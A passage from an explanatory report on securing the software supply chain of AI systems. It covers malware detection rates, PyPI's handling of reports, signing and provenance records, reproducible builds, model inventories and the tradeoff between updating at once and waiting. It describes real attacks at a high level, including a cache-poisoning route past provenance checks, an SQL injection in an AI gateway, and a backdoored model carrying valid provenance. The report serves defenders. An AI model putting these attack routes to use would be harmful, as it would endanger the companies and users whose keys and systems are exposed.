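A second detector could examine the flagged releases. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would confirm about 18 of the 19 malicious releases and wrongly flag about 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones. About 64% of the remaining alarms would be real, but one more attack would be missed.

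Detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes. The results from Guo and colleagues imply that GuardDog wrongly flagged about 179 harmless packages and IntelGuard 108. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared about three false alarms, but they shared about 29. If the second detector in the invented example repeated the first one's mistakes ten times as often as chance would predict, about 100 false alarms would remain and only 15% of alarms would be real. It therefore helps to choose a second check that uses different evidence, for example by running a package that a static tool has flagged.

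The same arithmetic explains why benchmark results look so good. Nearly half the packages in Guo and colleagues' test were malicious, so 98% of IntelGuard's alarms were correct. With the same error rates and only 20 malicious releases in 100,000, little more than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The real share would probably be higher, because the harmless packages in the test were popular, and popular packages tend to cause more false alarms.

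Montaruli and colleagues collected 91,949 releases from PyPI over 37 days in the spring of 2025 and counted 216 of them as malicious. They tested their detector on these releases at several settings.

| False alarms allowed, as a share of harmless releases | Malicious releases caught (of 216) | False alarms | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
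| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% |

The count of 216 came from public malware databases and the researchers' own checks of flagged releases, so it leaves out any malware that neither found. Other studies report only how many alarms were correct. *MalGuard* (2025), for instance, scanned 64,348 PyPI packages, flagged 144 and confirmed 113 of those (78%) as malicious. Without knowing how many malicious packages it missed, a company can't tell whether it detects malware better than other tools or only flags more obvious cases.

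### What PyPI catches

PyPI introduced automatic malware checks in 2020 and switched them off two years later. To find out why, Vu, Newman and Meyers (*A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, 2022) interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and a security researcher. Each week, administrators could spend about 20 minutes on malware reports and were already removing about 20 malicious packages, which would take all of that time at a minute each. The administrators considered even one false alarm per 10,000 harmless releases too many, but the tools that Vu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged at least 15% of harmless packages.

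PyPI instead relies heavily on outside researchers and users to report malware. It received more than 2,000 reports in 2025, when people published over 3.9 million new files. It handled 66% of the reports within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days. Response times were similar in the previous period, from August 2023, when PyPI (2024) reported resolving over 90% within 24 hours.

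These times are counted from when someone reports a package, which may be long after its release. Popular packages get quick attention. PyPI received 13 user reports in the March attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx, but people still downloaded the packages many times before it acted. A company that installs new releases immediately can't count on PyPI to remove a malicious one first.

### Admission to an internal mirror

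If the PDF library passes, the company can copy that version to an internal mirror, a private server that supplies packages to its developers and build machines. The mirror offers only approved versions, so a new malicious release can't reach those machines until someone approves it. This works only if the company also stops its installers from downloading packages directly from PyPI.

Someone has to run the mirror and review updates, and slow reviews delay security fixes. Some companies add a waiting period for new releases. The mirror can keep supplying a malicious version after PyPI has removed it, so the company needs to withdraw approved versions when new evidence appears. The screening tools should run on machines that hold no publishing keys or other secrets, since attackers got into LiteLLM through the Trivy scanner.

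A company gets far fewer false alarms than PyPI because it uses far fewer packages than PyPI hosts. Montaruli and colleagues tested their detector on 584 Python dependencies of a large software company, which had 1,596 releases in 37 days. At the setting that had caught 91% of the malicious releases on PyPI, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or about 1.2 a day. No one attacked those dependencies during the test, so the study couldn't measure how many attacks the company would have caught.

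### Thousands of transitive packages

An AI system may have thousands of transitive dependencies. No company could fully audit each one by hand, but automatic screening is practical. The 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted average about 27,000 lines each, roughly nine times as many as the packages on which Guo and colleagues timed GuardDog. If scanning time grows in proportion to code length, one machine could scan all 11,508 in about three days. At GuardDog's false-alarm rate of about 2.5%, engineers would have some 280 false alarms to review, which would take about 47 hours at ten minutes each.

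Updates would be a bigger burden. If all 11,508 packages produced false alarms at the same rate as the 584 in Montaruli and colleagues' test, there would be about 25 false alarms a day. Few companies use that many packages, and companies don't have to install every release. They can also reduce false alarms by accepting more missed attacks in packages that could do less damage.

The company should rank packages first by what each one could access. Any package on the AI gateway's server needs careful screening, while one on a test machine with no secrets may need only an automatic scan. The PDF library should be checked more closely for vulnerabilities if it will open files from strangers, because an attacker could send a file made to exploit a flaw. Running the library in a separate process without keys or network access would limit the damage and reduce the screening it needs.

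Companies can also share audits. Thousands of companies use the same version of PyTorch and gain little by each reviewing its code separately. Mozilla's cargo-vet tool lets Rust developers record their audits and import those of organisations they trust. A shared audit should identify the exact file by its hash and list what the reviewer looked for, since someone who checked for malware may not have looked for accidental flaws. If many companies rely on one reviewer, they will all miss whatever that person missed, so the most exposed components need more than one reviewer.

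The company can reduce the work further by removing dependencies it doesn't use. Many Python libraries have optional features that require extra packages. If the PDF library needs a large image-processing package only to read handwriting, and the handbook is all typed, the company can leave that feature out and have one fewer package to screen at every update.

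## What do signatures, build records and inventories prove?

Suppose the company has approved one version of the PDF library. So far, the company has mostly checked what the code does. Signatures and build records are evidence of where the file came from, and an inventory lists the products that contain it. None of them can show that the code is safe, but each supports a narrower claim that a computer can check in seconds.

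### Signatures

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or pipeline approved a file's exact bytes. This proof holds wherever the file is copied, which is the main argument of *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025). The company can copy the PDF library from PyPI to its internal mirror, and from there to an offline machine, and check the same signature each time.

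The company also has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious package with their own key. This was awkward with PGP, an older system in which maintainers kept long-lived personal keys. PyPI has replaced PGP signatures with attestations, which are signed statements about a file. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build them, lists ease of use and PyPI's ability to verify them among the improvements.

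Registries can sign files too, which proves who distributed a file rather than who built it. That could have helped with torchtriton, where the installer took a package from PyPI instead of PyTorch's server. But signatures only help if the installer checks them. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, has supported registry signatures since 2019, but installers still don't enforce them by default, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

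### Trusted Publishing

Trusted Publishing proves that an upload came from a pipeline the project had registered. A maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and workflow may publish the package, and the workflow then receives short-lived tokens with limited rights (PyPI, 2025).

Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, written after the March attack on LiteLLM, says that this approach "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that nobody can use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package. The first claim is right about stolen PyPI tokens, provided the project deletes its old tokens. The second claim is too strong, because the attacker behind LiteLLM 1.107.0 used stolen GitHub accounts to start and approve a release in the genuine pipeline.

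The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, has called npm's version of Trusted Publishing "not yet ready for adoption in critical projects". It pointed out that maintainers could still publish with tokens, and that someone who took over an account could switch the feature off. It also complained that maintainers of hundreds of packages had to set it up by hand for each one.

GitHub, which runs npm, has since dealt with part of this, though a stolen account is still a danger. GitHub introduced bulk configuration in February 2026. A package can now also have several trusted pipelines, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Some maintainers had previously kept a long-lived token for releases that their one registered pipeline didn't cover.

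### From commit to installation

The table follows the PDF library from a change in its code to the company's machine, assuming the library's developers use GitHub and Trusted Publishing.

| Step | Who signs or vouches | Who checks | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer changes the code | The developer may sign the change, and a colleague may approve it | GitHub, if the project has set such rules | Which accounts wrote and approved the change |
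| The release workflow starts | GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token | Sigstore and PyPI | Which repository and workflow is making the request |
| The workflow builds the package and signs an attestation | The workflow, with a temporary key that Sigstore certifies | PyPI, when it receives the file | That this workflow vouched for this file |
| The workflow uploads the package | PyPI gives it a short-lived upload token | PyPI | That the project had registered this workflow |
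| The company installs the package | PyPI lists the file's hash | The installer | That the download matches the listed file |
| The company checks the attestation | Nobody signs anything new | The company, if it chooses to | That the file came from the workflow it expected |

Sigstore is a free signing service that issues a certificate tying a temporary key to the workflow's identity, so maintainers have no signing key to store or lose. According to Sigstore, projects that use Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub workflow produce attestations by default. The last row of the table is the weak point, because it happens only if the company decides to do it.

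Attestations need a common format so that different tools can read them, and in-toto provides one. Each signed statement contains a file's hash and a claim about that file. If a project makes a statement for every step, users can confirm that the file leaving one step is the file that entered the next. A provenance record is a statement whose claim covers the source, the build platform and the build settings.

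SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard for how far to trust a build record, also called provenance. At Build Level 1, the record only has to exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service has to produce and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one can't alter another or reach the signing key. SLSA (2026) puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2.

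### How many projects publish records, and who checks them

By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used Trusted Publishing. It accounted for over 20% of the year's uploads, and 17% of uploads came with an attestation, according to PyPI.

Other figures differ widely because they count different things. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations or similar records for the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. The packages counted include many that nobody has updated for years. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) looked at npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024 and found signed provenance for 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a broader sample. These higher figures are the better guide for a company that mostly uses popular, active packages.

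There is much less evidence that users check the records. In November 2025, pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, introduced an optional setting that refuses to install a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on. That count leaves out private projects, but it is tiny for an ecosystem in which a single package, semver, gets a billion downloads a week.

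The setting also blocks legitimate releases. With it on, pnpm could not install 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular packages or 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. Of the 16 popular packages that failed, 14 did so because of semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for people on an older version. pnpm flagged the fix as a possible takeover, and 994 of the repositories had made an exception for it.

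Santos-Grueiro then replayed the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17. The other 24 belonged to packages with no earlier records, so the rule could not detect that a record was missing. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence. Thirteen of those needed only a provenance record from the attacker's own repository, because the rule checks what kind of evidence a release has but not which project the evidence names.

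A company can avoid that loophole by checking the signer's identity, but it has to choose which parts to check. The full identity includes the branch or tag, and many projects create a new tag for every release. Requiring an exact match raised an alert on 75.8% of the packages that had at least two signed releases. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%. Santos-Grueiro suggests requiring the same repository and workflow, accepting any tag, and checking the branch only for projects that maintain several versions on separate branches.

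### Rebuilding the file

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical file. If a second party's build matches the project's, that is stronger evidence than a signature, because the second party got the same result without trusting the project's pipeline. To do this, they need to know which source and tools the project used, and many projects don't record this properly.

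Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild the latest versions of 34,005 packages from four registries, using only public information. They accepted small differences that don't affect what the code does, such as timestamps. Among packages without build records, the share of completed rebuilds that matched the published version ranged from 53% on npm to 87% on crates.io, the Rust registry.

Those percentages leave out the rebuilds that failed. On PyPI, only 49% of attempts produced a file to compare, and 65% of those files matched, so about 32% of attempts verified the package. For npm the figure was 27%. The researchers had also excluded packages with no link to public source code, which made up 15% to 42% of packages, depending on the registry.

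The rate was much higher for PyPI packages with attestations, at about 75%. But when Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages without using the attestations, it fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Projects that publish attestations seem to have tidier builds, so requiring attestations from other projects would probably help less than the raw comparison suggests.

A mismatch between a published package and its rebuild is weak evidence of tampering. The developers of one Python package, tidesurf, used version 3.2.3 of a build tool, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different files. Differences like this were the most common cause of mismatches. Recording the exact version of every build tool would prevent many of them.

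Python packages with compiled parts matched far less often than pure Python ones, because compiled output depends on the compiler and its settings. This matters for AI systems because PyTorch and vLLM both contain a lot of compiled code.

Google's OSS Rebuild project publishes the results of its own rebuilds, so not every company has to do this work itself. In a test on 600 popular packages, OSS Rebuild verified 26%, Solarin and colleagues' system verified 55%, and 39% could not be verified by either.

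### A valid record on a malicious release

An attacker inside the genuine pipeline gets genuine records, which limits what any of these records can prove. This happened to TanStack in May 2026, at the start of the attack that later reached Mistral. The attacker used a misconfigured workflow to plant files in a cache that the release workflow shared. When the release workflow ran, the planted code stole the workflow's identity token and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and branch, so a user who had checked every field would have accepted the malicious files.

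LiteLLM's October release is another example of a compromised pipeline that produced valid signatures. Cesarano and Monperrus mistakenly give the March release as the example.

Accounts differ on whether a higher SLSA level would have stopped the TanStack attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that StepSecurity said the packages carried valid Level 3 records. The SLSA project says the build service didn't meet Level 3, which forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another uses. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the requirement is specific and the attack clearly broke it. A build service with better isolation would have blocked this route.

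SLSA Build Level 3 would have done little against the October attack on LiteLLM, where the attacker changed the pipeline's build instructions. According to SLSA, isolating a build can't guarantee that its source code or settings are trustworthy. SLSA has separate levels for source code, under which records show whether a change went through the required review. Those records might have exposed an attacker who switched off the review rules, but only if users had refused releases without such records.

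Rebuilding can catch some attacks that signatures can't, but it can't catch harmful code in the source itself. A clean rebuild from TanStack's source would have lacked the planted code, so it wouldn't have matched the published files.

Defenders of signing reply that it leaves attackers fewer ways in. Santos-Grueiro's census of 4,229 malicious npm package versions from April 2023 to September 2026 gives this some support, because attackers published 119 of them, or about 3%, through a project's own trusted pipeline. However, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any earlier build record, so most attackers had an easier route. The share published through trusted pipelines will probably rise as more projects close the easier routes.

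npm has added a further barrier called staged publishing, in which the pipeline can only propose a release and a maintainer approves it later. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends approving from a trusted device and setting the pipeline so that it can't publish directly. With that setting, TanStack's stolen token could have proposed the malicious versions but not released them. Since September 2026, maintainers have also had to wait for a malware scan before they can approve. A busy maintainer might still approve a harmful version that the scan had missed, since nothing in the source would look wrong.

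The other reply is that records speed up investigations, and the cases supporting it are more convincing. In *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, Martin-Jones credits Trusted Publishing and attestations with letting responders audit the Ultralytics attack while it was happening. A missing record can be just as useful, as it was with mistralai 2.4.6. In the TanStack case, both workflow runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure. SLSA notes that an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught the packages within minutes.

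Nobody has measured how much time these records save on average. But they take a project very little effort once its pipeline produces them automatically, and an investigator can't create them afterwards.

### Inventories

The usual form of inventory is a software bill of materials (SBOM). For each component, it generally gives the name, version, supplier and a standard identifier, and often a hash and licence. It also shows which components depend on which others. An SBOM is evidence that its producer found these components in the product at a certain time. A signature on the SBOM would show who made it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is complete.

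The two main formats for software inventories are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, began as a way to track licences, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, began as a security tool. Both now cover licences and security, so a company can usually pick whichever its scanners and customers support.

An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) adds models and datasets to a software inventory. A good model entry lists the version and file hashes, the model it was adapted from, the training data, the licence and the intended use. CycloneDX has supported such entries since 2023 and SPDX since 2024. Publishers can still omit these details, and a company that downloads a model may be unable to find out what data it was trained on.

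Software inventories also have gaps, because the tools that produce them can miss compiled libraries and copied code. Containers are difficult to inventory because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a container may combine several older containers with packages from different registries, and no single file lists everything inside.

Some laws require inventories, but a company mainly uses them after an incident, to find out where it runs a component. For example, a company with an inventory for every product could have searched for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, the malicious versions from March, and had a list of affected systems in minutes. The list would include systems where an agent framework had installed LiteLLM as a dependency.

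This works only if the company makes a new inventory for every build and keeps the old ones. The March versions were on PyPI for about two and a half hours, so a weekly inventory could easily have missed them. An inventory of the finished product would also leave out tools that ran only during the build, such as Trivy, the scanner attackers used to get into LiteLLM. The company should list the tools in its pipelines too, and store the inventories where responders can search them quickly.

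### Why models are harder

Cesarano and Monperrus identify four gaps that make these methods work less well for AI systems. They call them verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

Verifiability means an outsider can confirm that a file is what its producer claims. Outsiders can check ordinary software by rebuilding it, but training the same model twice gives different weights. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic, starting with 10^20, adding 1 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the small differences build up over millions of training steps.

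An attacker who controlled a training cluster could therefore produce a backdoored model with a valid provenance record, and no rebuild would expose it. Cesarano and Monperrus propose using hashes to check the repeatable steps, such as preparing the data and converting the finished file, so that only the training step has to be taken on trust. Special hardware could attest to what ran during training, but they say such attestation doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

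Versioning means being able to fix every part of a system to versions that work together. The parental-leave chatbot searches the handbook with an index that one model produced. If a developer updates that model and forgets to rebuild the index, the search gets worse, but no package tool reports a conflict. A company can prevent this on its own machines by recording the hashes of the model and the index and updating them together. It can't do the same for a model behind a provider's API, because the provider decides which versions to keep running.

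Observability means noticing that behaviour has changed and finding out why. If the chatbot starts giving worse answers after two weeks in which someone changed the index, the prompt and a safety filter, the usual dashboards will still show fast responses and few errors. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend labelling every answer with the versions of everything that produced it, and watching for shifts in the answers. After an attack, the company could also use the labels to find the answers that a tampered component had affected.

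Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a model and everything made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the data where feasible, but no system linked the dataset to all the models derived from it.

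Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent this kind of family tree, partly because a model can have several parents. That seems too pessimistic, since a SLSA record can list many inputs, which could include two parent models. They are more persuasive when they argue that companies often have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data secret. A better format won't change that. AI-BOMs have the same problem, and they mostly describe single models without linking them to related models.

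Signing can still establish who released a model and whether anyone has altered it since. OpenSSF's Model Signing project, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, provides a tool that hashes each of a model's files and signs the list of hashes. The signature covers the settings, templates and scripts as well as the weights, so a user could detect if someone swapped a configuration file after the publisher signed it. Signing gives no protection if the publisher's training data or signing process was compromised.

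The signature also stops applying when a company changes the files, for example by converting a pickle model to safetensors or compressing the weights to save memory. The company then needs to sign the new files itself and record the hashes of the originals, or it won't be able to show later which published model the new files came from.

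## Is it safer to update at once or to wait?

For most companies the best policy is probably to wait a few days before installing ordinary releases but to install fixes for serious flaws straight away. A company that installs every new release at once may install a malicious one before anyone notices. Most malicious releases of popular packages disappear within hours, so even a short wait avoids most of them. But waiting also delays fixes, and attackers sometimes exploit a published flaw within a day or two.

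### Pinning and lock files

Pinning stops a dependency from changing until someone decides to update it. Developers who pin only their direct dependencies can still receive new versions of the packages those depend on. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every dependency, direct and transitive. It usually also includes a hash of each file, so that the installer rejects a substitute even if it comes from the company's own mirror. Locking two Python programs can produce a file of more than 500 lines. Version 26.1 of pip can install from Python's standard lock file, though the *Announcement* from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, describes this support as experimental.

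Pinning to an earlier version protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, because the attackers published under new version numbers. But pinning also blocks security fixes. Version 1.83.10 came out in April 2026, and in early December it was still the second most downloaded version of the past quarter, with 8.9 million downloads, according to the PyPI download tracker pepy.tech. LiteLLM had recommended that version after fixing a serious flaw, and many users probably pinned it then. They avoided the malicious October release but have missed more than seven months of security fixes.

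### Waiting periods

With a waiting period, the installer ignores releases younger than a set age. Suppose a company sets the period to seven days and a project publishes version 2.1 on Monday. The company's installer keeps using version 2.0 until the following Monday. If the registry removes 2.1 on the afternoon of its release, the company never installs it.

Package managers have quickly added support for waiting periods. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) surveys the tools and counts five JavaScript package managers that added the feature within six months. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* notice lists the JavaScript defaults, and pipx's *Dependency cooldown* gives the equivalent settings for pip and uv, a newer Python installer. Dependabot, in the last row of the table, is GitHub's tool for proposing updates.

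| Tool | Setting | If the user sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| pip 26.1 | `--uploaded-prior-to` | No wait |
| uv 0.9.17 | `--exclude-newer` | No wait |
| npm 11.10 | `min-release-age`, in days | No wait |
| pnpm 11 | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes | One day |
| Yarn 4, recent versions | `npmMinimalAgeGate`, in minutes | One day |
| Dependabot | `cooldown`, in days | Three days, except for security updates |

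The units are easy to confuse. Someone who copies the number 7 from npm's settings into pnpm's gets a wait of seven minutes.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects between July 2025 and April 2026, before Dependabot made a wait the default. Only 135 had adopted one. Among the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a tool that checks settings. One such tool, zizmor, warns by default about any wait shorter than seven days, so a week may be popular more because of zizmor's default than because of any calculation.

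A waiting period covers only the installs that use it. A developer who sets one in a project can still bypass it by running pip elsewhere on the same laptop. A pip setting also has no effect on Docker images, so it would not have stopped anyone from downloading LiteLLM's malicious "latest" image in October.

Attackers can also change an old version. *Dependency cooldowns* describes the attack on the Trivy scanner as a different kind of case, because TeamPCP overwrote existing versions. A rule based on a version's age may not detect such a change, but a pinned hash would.

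### How quickly malicious releases disappear

Datadog Security Labs reports that people discovered the malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, about three hours after release. The compromised packages in the attack on Nx, a set of build tools, were available for around four hours. The table lists both attacks with the cases from earlier sections.

| Malicious release | Date | Time available |
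|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | December 2024 | About 12 hours |
| Nx | August 2025 | About 4 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 2026 | About 2.5 hours |
| axios | March 2026 | About 3 hours |
| mistralai 2.4.6 | May 2026 | About 3 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| agent-framework | November 2026 | Under an hour |

A one-day wait would have avoided all of them. But these were attacks on popular packages, and attacks that nobody has found can't be counted. William Woodruff, who made an influential case for waiting periods in November 2025, examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week, so the other two might have got past a seven-day wait.

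Little-known malicious packages can stay available much longer. *CHASE* (2026) cites one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and remained on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 malicious PyPI packages with 39,420 downloads in three months. Waiting a week does little against packages like these, so a company still needs to check the name and code of any new package it installs.

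Datadog also warns that attackers may write code that stays inactive until the waiting period has passed. Few seem to do this now. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found that 94.4% of the malicious packages it studied ran their attack code during installation. If waiting becomes normal, attackers will have more reason to delay their attacks, and waiting will then help only if someone examines the code in the meantime.

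### How quickly attackers exploit published flaws

*SoK* (2026) examined flaws that entered a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median time from publication to listing was between two and five days, and 24% to 30% of the flaws were listed on or before the day of publication. Updating quickly can't protect a company from an attack that happens before a fix is available.

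*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) gives a median of 298 days for 2,389 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation came after disclosure. The two figures differ so much mainly because *SoK* leaves out everything listed after 90 days, while the 298-day median includes old flaws that a catalogue added years later. Catalogue dates are also imperfect, because a flaw may be listed well after the first attack.

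Most flaws are never known to be exploited, so neither median describes a typical flaw. But when attackers do exploit a flaw soon after publication, the two-to-five-day figure means a company that waits a week to update will often be too late.

Attackers who read the fix can sometimes start before the flaw is disclosed. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with public fixes on GitHub and found that developers had committed the fix before disclosure in 97.1% of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. This gap can also help users who wait. If the project releases the fix soon after writing it, a seven-day wait may end before most attackers hear about the flaw. Waiting is riskier when the release and the disclosure come close together, as they did for LiteLLM in April 2026.

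### CVE-2026-42208

The LiteLLM flaw was an SQL injection vulnerability in the code that checked callers' keys. The gateway inserted whatever text a caller supplied as a key directly into a database query, so someone without a valid key could change the query and expose the provider keys stored in the database. According to LiteLLM, the flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6.

The Hacker News (2026) dates the corrected release, 1.83.7, to 19 April. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, a report for the security company Sysdig, gives the later events:

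| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes an advisory in its own repository |
| Friday 24 April, 16:17 | The advisory enters GitHub's global database, which supplies Dependabot and other tools |
| Sunday 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig observes the first attack |

Clark's widely repeated figure of 36 hours and seven minutes is measured from the second of these events. The attack came more than five days after LiteLLM's own advisory and about a week after the fix. An attacker could have started earlier than Friday, because LiteLLM's public change list for the release mentioned a corrected database query.

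The attacker went directly to the parts of the database that hold provider keys and secret settings. Clark did not confirm a theft and saw no sign that anyone later used stolen keys. This was only the first attack that one company observed, so other gateways may have been attacked earlier, and many were probably never attacked.

A company with a strict seven-day wait could not have installed version 1.83.7 until some point on 26 April, so it was probably still exposed when the first attack came. It might have stayed exposed for only a few hours after that, but 26 April was a Sunday, and a company that updated on Monday would have been exposed for at least another day. The same policy would have avoided version 1.107.0 in October with days to spare.

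### Adding up the two risks

A simple formula can combine the risks:

Expected loss at waiting time *d* = (*M* × *u*(*d*) × *C*₁) + (*V* × *e*(*d*) × *C*₂)

The first half covers malicious releases. *M* is the number the company can expect each year in the packages it uses, *u*(*d*) is the chance that one is still undetected after *d* days, and *C*₁ is the cost of installing it. The second half covers unintentional flaws. *V* is the number of serious flaws fixed each year, *e*(*d*) is the chance that attackers exploit one against this company before *d* days have passed, and *C*₂ is the cost if they do.

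For LiteLLM in 2026, *M* was two. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose LiteLLM fixes four serious flaws a year, and either kind of attack does 100 units of damage to a company because the attacker gets all its provider keys. One company's gateway is open to the internet, and another's is on a private network, where few attackers can reach it.

| Wait | Malicious release still undetected | Flaw exploited first, open gateway | Flaw exploited first, private gateway | Expected loss, open | Expected loss, private |
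|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 200 | 200 |
| 1 day | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 18 | 10.4 |
| 7 days | 2% | 20% | 1% | 84 | 8 |
| 30 days | 1% | 60% | 5% | 242 | 22 |

With a one-day wait, for example, the open gateway's loss is (2 × 0.05 × 100) + (4 × 0.02 × 100) = 18. Of these choices, one day is best for the open gateway and seven days is best for the private one, although the private gateway gains little from the extra six days. Moving the gateway off the internet makes waiting much less harmful, reducing the loss at every waiting time except zero.

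The top row is for a company that installs every release the moment it appears. A company that checks for updates once a day, at a random time, would have had about an 11% chance of installing a malicious release in March and 7% in October. Its loss from malicious releases would be about 18 instead of 200, so for the open gateway, not waiting would be about as good as waiting a day. Build servers that fetch the latest version dozens of times a day are much closer to the top row.

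Attacks that come before a fix exists would add the same amount to every row, so they don't affect the choice. The harm from each risk may also differ, since a malicious release can copy every secret on a developer's laptop, whereas a flaw in an image reader might only crash a program.

### Letting security fixes through

A company can install security fixes at once and wait a week for other releases. This keeps most of the protection against malicious releases and removes most of the extra risk from flaws. In April, Dependabot, which exempts security updates from the wait, could have proposed the LiteLLM fix on Friday afternoon, about 36 hours before the attack. The company would still have had to approve the fix before the weekend or have set such updates to install automatically.

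The exemption works only after an advisory reaches the tool. Between 19 and 24 April, Dependabot would have treated version 1.83.7 as an ordinary release. Clark points out that companies relying on CVE-based alerts or on CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws would not have learned of this flaw in time, so a company that runs an important component should also follow the project's own advisories.

An attacker could try to abuse the exemption by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix. The company should therefore rely on an advisory that someone other than the uploader has reviewed, choose the version listed there instead of the newest one, and scan the file before installing it. A scan takes seconds or minutes, so the delay matters little even when attackers are quick.

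Tools handle exceptions to the waiting period differently. *package managers need to cool down* reports that Hex, the installer for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically when the installed version has an advisory against it. A trial version of Rust's Cargo makes the developer name the exact new version and records the choice in the lock file. Cargo's method takes more effort, but it leaves no permanent list of exempt packages for someone to forget. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* treats waiting and auditing as separate jobs, and the audit finds installed versions that need a fix. A company that adopts the wait without the audit will probably fix flaws more slowly.

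### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait depend on others to install a malicious release and get hacked first. On this view, waiting is sensible for one company but can't work as advice for everyone, because if everyone waited, nobody would be left to warn the others.

In a discussion that carlana posted, Woodruff accepted that waiting is a kind of free-riding, but said that people who wait depend on security companies, which have a financial interest in finding malware quickly. These companies scan new releases whether or not anyone installs them. He cited the LiteLLM attack as one that scanners had detected without needing a victim.

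The March attack on LiteLLM is evidence for both sides. Sonatype says its automated tools detected and blocked the malicious versions within seconds. But PyPI acted on a report that a victim, FutureSearch, made after the malware crashed a machine. If Sonatype's account is right, its customers had protection almost immediately, while everyone else could install the malware for another two and a half hours. People who wait benefit from a scanner only if its owner tells the registry and the registry removes the package.

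Scanners also miss attacks. The detector from Montaruli and colleagues caught 92 of the 216 malicious releases in their test, or about 2.5 a day, at a setting that produced about two false alarms a day across PyPI. Several companies' scanners together would catch more, but if everyone waited seven days, an attack that all the scanners missed might go unnoticed until the eighth day and then reach everyone at once. That would raise *u*(*d*) in the formula. Choosing different waits would help, as would having some companies install new releases early on isolated machines with fake credentials and watch what happens.

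The free-rider essay proposes moving the delay to the registry. PyPI would notify a package's maintainers of each new release and hold it in a queue, where scanners would examine it before anyone could install it. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds most packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. A queue would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods, and in March the notice might have alerted LiteLLM's maintainers to a release they hadn't made. But the queue would delay security fixes for everyone unless PyPI had people to review urgent ones quickly.

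Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a release's age is little evidence of whether it deserves trust, and recommends judging each release on evidence. Sonatype sells tools that do this, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation. Still, the objection is right that waiting is useful because releases are examined in the meantime. A company with a good scanner can wait less, but it should keep some delay in case the scanner misses an attack.

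### Private early fixes

Publishing a fix helps attackers find the flaw in versions that people haven't updated yet. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites research from 2006 which found that both disclosures and patches increase attacks in the short run. AI models may now make it easier to work out an attack from a fix, and LiteLLM (2026) gives this as its reason for distributing some fixes privately first.

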